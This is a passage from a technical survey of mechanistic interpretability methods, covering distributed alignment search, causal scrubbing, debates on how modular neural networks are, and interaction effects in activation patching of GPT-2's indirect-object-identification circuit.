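The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of base-source pairs on which the network's answer after the swap equals the algorithm's:

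IIA = (number of matching answers) / (number of pairs tested)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on *hierarchical equality*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second pair. In a small network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer with eight coordinates per variable. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. The DAS figure is the best of three runs and comes from the training pairs, but the gap is large. An algorithm whose variable is the identity of the first object scored about 0.5.

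A second task shows that even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what a subspace contains. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But they also split this subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 0.98. The subspace probably held the identities of the two words, and later layers computed the relation between them. Swapping both words changes the answer in the same way as swapping the relation, so the first result is consistent with the subspace holding either.

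Standard DAS requires a manual search over k, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. An exhaustive search in a layer with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced *Boundless DAS*, which learns k along with the rotation. It gives coordinate number i a swapping weight of

mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

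where σ is the logistic function and b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. Coordinates well inside the boundaries have weights near 1, and those well outside have weights near 0. While β is large, coordinates near a boundary swap only partly, which lets gradient descent move the boundary. The researchers shrink β during training and round every weight to 0 or 1 for the final test.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

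Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model a price and told it to say yes only if the price was between two given amounts. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly.

The two-boundary algorithm has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit. It outputs "yes" if both are true. Suppose the limits are $1.30 and $8.55, the base price is $9.50 and the source price is $3.50. The base price passes only the lower check, so the algorithm outputs "no". The source price passes both. If the researcher replaces the base's upper-check value with the source's, the output changes to "yes". Boundless DAS searches for a subspace in Alpaca where the same kind of swap also changes Alpaca's output to "yes".

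| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | the lower check and the upper check | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first algorithm describes only one of the two checks, so the network has less to match. Its higher score therefore doesn't make it a competing explanation to the second algorithm. The first algorithm's IIA is above Alpaca's accuracy of 85%, which can happen when a swap corrects a mistake.

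Two further checks make it unlikely that these results are an artifact of the search. Wu and colleagues trained the left-boundary rotation on prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it without retraining on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. They also ran the search on a randomly initialised network of the same design. Its best IIA was 0.69, barely above the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common answer, and this IIA fell to zero when they changed the prompts.

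The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. Their variables depend only on the limits, which come before the price in the prompt, but Wu and colleagues searched mainly from the first digit of the price onwards. Alpaca could store the range at earlier tokens and read it from there when needed, and swaps at later tokens would then miss it. Wu and colleagues warn that failing to find a structure does not prove it is absent, because the network may encode it nonlinearly or researchers may not have proposed the right algorithm.

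### Where the assumptions enter

DAS tests some things that patching studies have to assume. It does not require variables to have additive effects. The two-boundary algorithm combines its variables with an AND, so their effects are not additive, and IIA measures how often the network's answers match that algorithm's. A violation of stable roles can also lower IIA, because the network's answer will often differ from the algorithm's if later layers offset a swap.

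Separate encoding enters through the partition, which gives each variable its own coordinates, and through the restriction to rotations. Rotated coordinates are at right angles, so DAS requires more than a linear encoding. Suppose a layer stores two values, a and b, as

h = a·u + b·v

where u and v have length 1 and overlap slightly, with u · v = 0.3. If a researcher swaps the component along u, the value of a in the patched activation becomes

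a(source) + 0.3 · [b(source) − b(base)]

If the values are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the two inputs differ in b, then a is off by 0.6. Swapping along a direction at right angles to v would set a correctly but disturb b. A linear map that does not preserve angles could change a alone. Superposition involves overlaps like this. IIA might not reveal the error in a, because a later layer that uses only the sign of a would still respond correctly.

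The requirement that a researcher can set the algorithm's variables independently assumes free recombination. This is harmless in hierarchical equality, because all four combinations of the two checks occur on real inputs. In the price-tagging task, one combination never occurs, because no price is both too low and too high. If the limits are again $1.30 and $8.55, the base price is $1.00 and the source price is $9.50, swapping in the source's upper check makes both checks false, and the algorithm still outputs "no". Alpaca then has to process a state that no prompt would produce. The researcher learns little from the result, because the answer was "no" on both inputs and would have stayed "no" if the swap had done nothing. During training, gradient descent may also find a subspace that changes the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

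Interpreting a DAS result still requires assuming that the subspace it finds has a single function. Sutter and colleagues observe that DAS relies almost entirely on the final output, whereas the definition of abstraction also covers the intermediate variables. A subspace that carries "the price is above the lower limit" could also carry other information, and IIA would change only if that information affected the answer on the tested pairs.

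Averaging makes the test more lenient than the definition. In the AND network, matching V₁ to the neuron H₁ fails the definition because the swap gives the wrong answer for one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, but the IIA is still 94%. Swapping nothing would score 75%, because most of these interventions should leave the answer unchanged. An IIA of 0.86 might reflect scattered errors or a consistent failure on one kind of pair. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let researchers choose how often each intervention occurs and how to combine the results. They also mention using the worst case instead of the average.

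Finally, calling a successful match "the algorithm" that the network runs assumes unique decomposition. Wu and colleagues argue only that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that tests a hypothesis about a network without changing the value of any variable in the hypothesis. If two activations carry the same value according to the hypothesis, exchanging them should make no difference. The researcher makes as many of these exchanges as the hypothesis allows and checks whether the network still performs as well.

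Redwood Research gives a toy example in which the input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D is true if either check is true. A fourth component, C, does not matter. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Start with an input such as (5, 6, 7), for which D is true.
2. Pick another input at random for which D is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
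3. For A, pick a new input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, separately pick one that agrees on the second number, such as (1, 3, 6). For C, pick any input.
4. Inside A and B, replace the numbers that should not matter with numbers from random inputs.
5. Compute D from the resulting activations and let the network finish its run.

The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average performance with the original network's. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial graphs whose structure they knew. The method could recognise correct hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but they also found limitations.

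Causal scrubbing requires only that the hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups. It needs no rotation or rule for translating activations into values, so it can accept hypotheses that are too detailed. For example, someone could claim that A carries the exact first number when it carries only whether that number is above 3. This claim allows exchanges only between inputs with the same first number, and those exchanges are also harmless under the true account. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. DAS instead changes a variable's value and requires the network's answer to change accordingly.

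Free recombination matters even more here than in DAS, because a single scrubbed run combines activations from many inputs. The method draws the inputs for A and B separately, which removes any link between the two components beyond their stated values. Suppose A and B make errors that cancel when both process the same input. Scrubbing would break this cancellation and lower performance, even if the hypothesis described both checks correctly. A fall in performance can mean that the hypothesis is wrong, that it leaves out a link between components, or that the network cannot handle the mixture of activations.

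## Four views on how far networks can be taken apart

All of these methods assume that a network's parts are separable to some degree. Researchers disagree about how far this is true and how much it matters. Some think networks are modular enough for the methods to work, while others think the parts interact too much for anyone to explain them one at a time. A third view is that modularity may come largely from the analyst, who chooses which units to study. A fourth is that any of the assumptions is acceptable if papers state it and test it. Much of the argument began outside AI, in economics, philosophy and the study of brain damage.

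### Networks are modular enough

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) gave a general reason to expect complex systems to have separable parts. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches contain about 1,000 parts each. Whenever one of them stops to answer the phone, the piece he is assembling falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he loses all his work on the unfinished watch. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only a few steps.

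If the chance of a call is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes 44 of every million watches he starts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes nine of every ten subassemblies (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. His estimate undercounts the time Hora spends on subassemblies that succeed, and the exact ratio is closer to 2,000, but his argument still holds. Systems with stable subsystems arise so much faster than those without that they should make up most complex systems in nature.

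Simon adds that such systems are often *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions between subsystems are weak compared with those inside them. His example is a building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large values all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number ε. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. In the long run, it depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperatures. A nearly decomposable network could contain strong interactions, but a researcher who treated each tightly connected group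 as one unit would lose little by ignoring the weak interactions between groups.

Simon's watchmaker argument applies only partly to trained networks, because training adjusts all the weights from the start rather than assembling finished pieces. His example of a safe is closer. Opening a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average by trial and error, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Training also gives each weight its own signal, the gradient, although this depends on all the other weights, while a click is valid whatever the other dials show. The comparison is a reason to think that training favours solutions whose pieces help independently, but it is not proof.

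Interpretability researchers have also found parts inside networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) proposed to find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. The proposal was based on three claims: that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models, which the paper calls universality. If separately trained models contain the same parts, the parts are less likely to be a quirk of one analysis, although researchers might find the same parts only because they used the same methods on every model.

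In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues compare a network to the weather or an economy, which have a great many densely connected variables, and argue that a much simpler description can still be faithful. Assembly code, for instance, describes exactly what a computer does while leaving out the hardware. A researcher can simplify a causal model by dropping variables, merging several into one, or treating different values as the same, and then use matching interventions on the two models to test whether the simplified one is still accurate. Geiger and colleagues trace this idea to a 1961 paper by Simon and Albert Ando.

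They also leave open what the parts are and treat each proposed set of parts as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. Networks suit such experiments better than brains or economies because researchers can measure and set every activation exactly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why a simple description of a network should exist. A network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, and these regularities make a short description possible. But people can use that description only if they can understand the concepts in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can understand these concepts "explanatory optimism" and do not argue that it is true.

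### The parts interact too much

Cartwright argues that some causal systems are modular but many are not. In a toaster, moving the lever pushes up the bread rack and breaks the circuit. Bolts join the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone, yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that each effect usually has some helping factor of its own, and the bolts might be one. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of the design that makes these causal laws hold, so undoing the bolts would produce a different machine with different laws.

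Her other example is a carburettor, which mixes fuel with air for a car engine. Cartwright, in *Causation*, writes its operation as four laws, of which two are

airflow = g(air pressure; β)

fuel leaving the tube = h(fuel in the tube, air pressure; γ)

β, γ and the parameters of the other two laws all depend on the shape of the chamber, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one law changes the others too. Pearl illustrates modularity with a circuit in which every connection has its own mechanism. Cartwright objects that separate mechanisms waste space and materials, and that engineers avoid this waste by using one structure for several functions.

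Patching avoids the toaster problem because a researcher can overwrite any activation without changing the weights. The carburettor is a better comparison because a network also has limited space, which favours reusing structure. Superposition may be one result of this. Retraining a head to change one behaviour could then change every other behaviour that depends on it.

Cartwright does not conclude that experiments on such systems are hopeless, only that they require more knowledge. Suppose a researcher changes u, which affects x₁ with strength b₁, to learn the strength c₁ with which x₁ affects an outcome y. If u also reaches y through other variables x₂ to xₘ, then

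Δy / (b₁Δu) = c₁ + A, where A = (b₂c₂ + … + bₘcₘ) / b₁

When someone patches an activation to change one concept, A is the effect of everything else that the patch changes. In a modular system, the researcher can find a u for which A is zero. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate A and subtract it, as doctors do when they give a control group a placebo with the same psychological effects as the drug.

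Psychologists faced a similar problem when they inferred how the normal mind is organised from what patients could no longer do after brain damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised the "locality" assumption behind these inferences, that the undamaged parts go on working as before. This is the assumption of stable roles applied to brains. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, observed that this assumption more or less equates what a structure does with what goes wrong without it. The two will differ if other regions compensate for the missing one, or break down because they relied on it.

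*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a reply to Farah, agrees that the locality assumption is doubtful but denies that researchers must therefore conclude that the mind uses distributed representations. In the terms used for networks, parts can encode information separately even if their roles are not stable.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand completely. They could run any experiment they liked on the chip, but according to *A dynamical perspective*, a later paper on gene regulation, they still could not produce a satisfying explanation of how it worked. Such methods might mislead if, for example, removing one transistor crashes one program but not another. The transistor might look specific to the first program when it actually performs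 an arithmetic step that the second program doesn't need.

Engineers design microprocessors with clearly separated parts, so Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is better evidence against the methods than against modularity. It also weakens the case that exact experimental access makes networks easy to explain, since Jonas and Kording had that access too.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott describe current AI networks as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections, and point out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation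 would also leave out unusual cases, and risks often arise in those cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's record is poor. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to another dataset. A months-long study of Chinchilla identified components for one task, but these did worse when the question format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers said they were giving lower priority to *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which are trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

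The argument from size is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. A circuit explains a single behaviour, and many short explanations could add up to a long one. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. This method doesn't assume that a model has separate components, but it still assumes that the model encodes different concepts separately. If making a model more honest also changes many unrelated things, the method is of limited use.

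### The analyst supplies the modularity

Suppose a network's output is y = a² − b², where a and b are the activations of two neurons. Their effects are additive, because the effect of changing one never depends on the other. An analyst could also describe the neurons by their sum, p = a + b, and their difference, q = a − b. Then y = pq, so the effect of changing p depends on q, and changing p does nothing when q is zero. The network is the same in both descriptions, so whether its parts interact depends on what the analyst counts as a part.

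Whether roles are stable also depends on how the network is divided into units. If each head in the IOI circuit is a separate unit, removing the name-movers causes the backup heads to take on a new role. If the name-movers and their backups form one unit, the takeover happens inside that unit, and researchers can describe it without saying that any other unit changed its role.

Simon himself concedes part of this. He says scientists stop dividing a system at a somewhat arbitrary point, since an astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary while a physicist keeps dividing the atom. He also leaves open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it seems hierarchical because they overlook whatever is not. Interpretability could have the same bias if researchers publish the circuits they find and drop the tasks where they find none.

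Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation of a network contains assumptions that the researcher brought to it. Researchers don't specify which features an SAE should find, but using one commits them to the idea that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. Some popular designs, which keep only the strongest activations or those above a threshold, also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2019 result that no method can separate the underlying factors in data without some assumption of this kind.

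The purpose of an explanation also matters. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a much coarser account than someone who wants to guarantee that it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that how to measure precision is also a choice. Cartwright similarly says of causes in general that the same factor in the same situation may count as a cause for one purpose and not for another.

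Geiger and colleagues want researchers to be free to choose their units, so that a restrictive theory does not rule out real structure. But Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, so a perfect match under such a map shows only that the map was flexible enough.

Some descriptions are still better than others, because analysts who choose the units cannot also choose how the network responds when they change them. An experimenter who chose p and q in the example would soon discover that they interact, and could look for better coordinates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that a network has a definite internal mechanism. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that each of its steps matches the network's activations at the corresponding layer, which is stricter than requiring the same final answers. The claim that modularity comes *entirely*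 from the analyst is plausible only for unrestricted maps, which researchers can avoid.

### Declare the assumptions and test them

Lin and Liu take no side on how modular networks are. They argue that papers making causal claims should state the assumptions behind them, as papers in economics do. An economist who estimates the effect of a training scheme, for example, may have to assume that one person's place on the scheme does not affect anyone else's earnings. Critics can then examine that assumption, though stating it does not show that it is true.

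Lin and Liu's slogan is "validation is not identification". Validation measures how well an explanation performs, with a score such as IIA. *Identification* assumptions are the conditions under which that score would support a causal conclusion. A high IIA might come from a spurious alignment that the search learned. An ablation with no effect might mean that the component does not matter, or that the network also stores the same information elsewhere. They think papers often report the score as if it also showed that those conditions hold.

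They checked this in two samples of interpretability papers.

| | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10, chosen deliberately | 30 |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| Material | abstracts and main text | titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers using a validation score in place of assumptions | 5 fully, 3 partly | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are settled |

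In the smaller sample, six of the ten papers partly discussed their assumptions, and four did not state them. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three examined how sensitive their results were. Only two papers clearly separated validation from identification, and both were studies of how these methods fail.

The larger sample adds less evidence than its size suggests. An abstract would not normally reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so finding no mention of one in 30 abstracts is weak evidence about the full texts. The coders also disagreed about how much each paper disclosed, giving the same label 57% of the time (Cohen's κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Another coder who repeated the exercise agreed with the settled labels barely more than chance would predict (κ = 0.08).

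The coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers do not state their assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rule was vague. The finding that no paper had a dedicated section is best supported for the ten papers whose main text the coder searched, and Lin and Liu do not claim that those ten represent the field.

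They propose a disclosure rule with five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports only an association.
2. If it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results change if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
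5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

For the IOI study, this would mean stating that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu would want the first two claims tested.

Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and need not meet the standards of causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They accept that disclosure sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to reject empty ones. The fourth requirement has a more serious weakness, because a paper could comply by describing a possible refutation without looking for it, even though Lin and Liu elsewhere ask authors to test or stress at least one assumption.

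### Where the views disagree

Each of the six assumptions raises a question on which these views differ. Simon, Farah and Cartwright were not writing about language models, so the predictions in the table are inferred from their arguments.

The views in the first two columns differ mostly over how much weak connections, taken together, change the result. Simon's definition allows interactions between groups as long as they stay below ε, and Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the connections in a network as individually weak. Researchers could test the view in the third column by regrouping components or changing coordinates to see whether a violation disappears, provided they limit how flexible the new description can be.

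| Question | Networks are modular enough | Parts interact too much | The analyst supplies the modularity | Declare and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the effects of components add up? | Nearly, between groups; strong interactions stay inside them | No; many weak interactions add up to a large one | Depends on the units and the output measure | In some cases; changing components jointly shows which |
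| Do other components keep their roles when one is removed? | Mostly, apart from a few identifiable backups | No; the rest of the network responds | Depends on whether a component and its backup count as one unit | In some cases; measuring the other components shows which |
| Does each unit have one function? | Yes, once researchers find the right units | No; new inputs keep revealing exceptions | Depends on how broadly the analyst describes a function | Perhaps on the inputs studied; other inputs need their own test |
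| Can one concept change without the others? | Yes, with the right map | Rarely; other concepts change too | Yes, if the map is flexible enough | To a degree that papers should measure |
| Does the network treat recombined activations as normal? | Usually, because groups affect each other in few ways | Often not; recombination breaks links the network relies on | Depends on which exchanges the analyst allows | For some exchanges; papers should check for unusual pathways |
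| Do intervention results pick out one structure? | Yes, at a given level of detail; different models and methods agree | No; short accounts are incomplete and may conflict | No; several descriptions fit equally well | Only under assumptions that papers should state |

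## Whether the effects of components add up

Researchers usually patch components one at a time and then draw conclusions about several at once. For example, they rank attention heads by their separate effects and keep the highest-ranked ones as a circuit. This is safe only if the effect of changing several components together is close to the sum of their separate effects, which is sometimes not the case. GPT-2 small can still do the indirect object identification (IOI) task when any one of its later MLP blocks is removed, but not when all of them are. More recent studies have measured how far combined effects differ from the sum and when this happens.

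### What noising and denoising measure

Noising and denoising give different results for AND and OR gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the gap between the two methods. Information about the prompt reaches later layers both through a component M, such as an attention head, and by routes that avoid M, because the residual stream runs past every component and the other heads in the same layer also write to it. The routes that avoid M are its *bypass*.

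Let Y(b, m) be the output metric when the bypass is in state b and M is in state m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Y(1, 1) is the ordinary clean run and Y(0, 0) the ordinary corrupted run. Denoising M produces Y(0, 1), and noising M produces Y(1, 0). The researcher compares each patched run with the run it started from, so denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*,

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

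and noising measures the *natural indirect effect*,

NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the *interaction term*:

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Hence NIE = PIE + INT. Denoising and noising both measure the effect of switching M between clean and corrupted, but denoising does so with the bypass corrupted and noising with the bypass clean. INT is how much the state of the bypass changes M's effect.

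The table shows this for a sum, an AND gate and an OR gate, where M and its bypass each supply a 0 or a 1.

| Gate | Y(0, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(1, 1) | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the sum, M contributes 1 regardless of the bypass. In the AND gate, M has an effect only if the bypass is clean, so the noising effect is entirely interaction. In the OR gate, a clean bypass makes M redundant, so the interaction exactly cancels the pure effect.

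Interaction can also reverse the direction of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a medical study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and protect against it in older people, so a single estimate of alcohol's effect would describe neither group.

If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", PIE becomes NIE and NIE becomes PIE, apart from their signs. The algebra therefore gives no reason to think that denoising reveals a component's true effect and that noising contaminates it, although the word "pure" can suggest this. When the two prompts differ only in which name comes second, either could serve as the clean one. PIE is the more appropriate measure only if the corrupted prompt is a neutral background against which to judge M.

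### What makes the interaction large

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built such gates in a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads. For the AND and OR gates, each head adds 1 to the stream. If x is the total, then

AND: output = max(0, x − 1)

OR: output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The heads behave the same way in both cases. The AND function is flat up to x = 1 and then rises, while the OR function rises up to x = 1 and then stays flat. If the function were a straight line over the whole range, the heads' effects would add up.

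Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth functions. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ contains the second derivatives of the output, averaged over the states between the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (greatest curvature between the runs)

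The interaction is zero if M doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the output add up, as they do when the later layers respond linearly. In a transformer, the attention weights, MLP blocks and layer normalisation make the response nonlinear.

Suppose the output is z + z², where z is the sum of what M and its bypass write, and both write 0 on the corrupted prompt. If each writes 1 on the clean prompt, PIE is 2, NIE is 4 and INT is 2, or half of the noising effect. If each writes only 0.1, PIE is 0.11, NIE is 0.13 and INT is 0.02, or about 15% of the noising effect. Using more similar prompts therefore shrinks the interaction faster than the effect. Shrinking only M's change helps less, because the effect and the interaction then fall at roughly the same rate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six IOI heads from clean to corrupted,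 with the bypass unchanged, and found that INT grew about linearly with the distance moved.

To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked all attention heads by average PIE and by average NIE, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
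| IOI | the two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than (completing a year) | an earlier starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | an earlier starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The pattern fits the bound, but similar wording doesn't reliably mean that the two rankings will agree. The Greater-Than prompts differ only in the last two digits of a year, yet their rankings agree poorly. Agreement depends on how far the activations move, which researchers have to measure.

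Rank correlations also exaggerate some disagreements. Most heads have little effect on any one task, but their order affects the correlation as much as the order of the important heads. A correlation of 0.15 between noising and denoising means that the two methods rank the heads very differently, but not that interactions make up 85% of the effects.

Some benchmarks make the additivity assumption look safer than it is. Tracr compiles simple algorithms into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuits in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr puts each variable in its own subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its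 bypass can interact only when an operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. A circuit-finding method that assumes additivity can therefore do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

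| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name-mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name-mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
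| L10H7 | negative name-mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The roles of the heads help explain these numbers. A name-mover's clean output contains "Mary", so inserting it into any run raises the logit for "Mary". Removing it from a clean run has little effect, partly because other heads then contribute more. An S-inhibition head only steers the name-movers away from "John". This steering is essential in the clean run, but the corrupted prompt usually contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so steering attention within it can hardly favour one of them over the other.

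Each method therefore misses some important heads. A researcher who used only noising would rank the name-mover L9H6 third from last and might conclude that it harms performance. Denoising alone leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads out of the top 26, while noising includes all nine. These figures are also averages across prompts, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts was larger than its average.

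Using more similar prompts doesn't solve this. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, PIE and NIE nearly agree, but none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. The interactions shrink partly because the comparison no longer depends on the heads that produce them.

### Sets of components

Components can also interact with one another when researchers change them together. Let Δ(S) be the fall in the output when someone noises every component in the set S. For two components,

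Δ(A, B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the *cross-interaction*. It equals the amount by which A's effect changes once B is already gone. A larger set has one such term for every subset of two or more components. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that makes 325 pairs and about 67 million terms in all.

For the same gate, xINT has the opposite sign to INT. Noising both inputs lowers the output by 1 in either gate. The effects of noising each input separately sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, so xINT is −1 for AND and +1 for OR.

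Knocking out heads in GPT-2 small shows how large these terms can be. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75, and this drop was the larger of the two on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added up, replacing all the heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19, about two-thirds more than the measured drop. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

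The size and sign of the 118 outside heads' contribution therefore depend on the circuit. These heads help the model while the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name by about 1.08 logits once the circuit is removed.

Addition seems to be more accurate within the circuit, where the 26 separate noising effects sum to 5.66 and the joint effect is 4.75. But the error is modest because large interactions in opposite directions largely offset each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, which sum to −3.49. This makes sense because the S-inhibition heads use what the others write, so removing either head in a pair makes the other less useful. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name-mover have positive cross-interactions, which sum to +2.62. The negative name-movers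 do less harm without S-inhibition, and removing L8H6 alone roughly halves the harm each of them does.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the Greater-Than task. Removing the MLP block MLP1 from GPT-2 small lowers performance by 0.374 logits, and removing the next block, MLP2, lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 expected from adding the separate effects. The two blocks overlap in function, so testing them separately understates their joint importance. MLP0 has a negative cross-interaction with each of the next three blocks, as expected if the later blocks depend on its output.

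### Several sufficient causes

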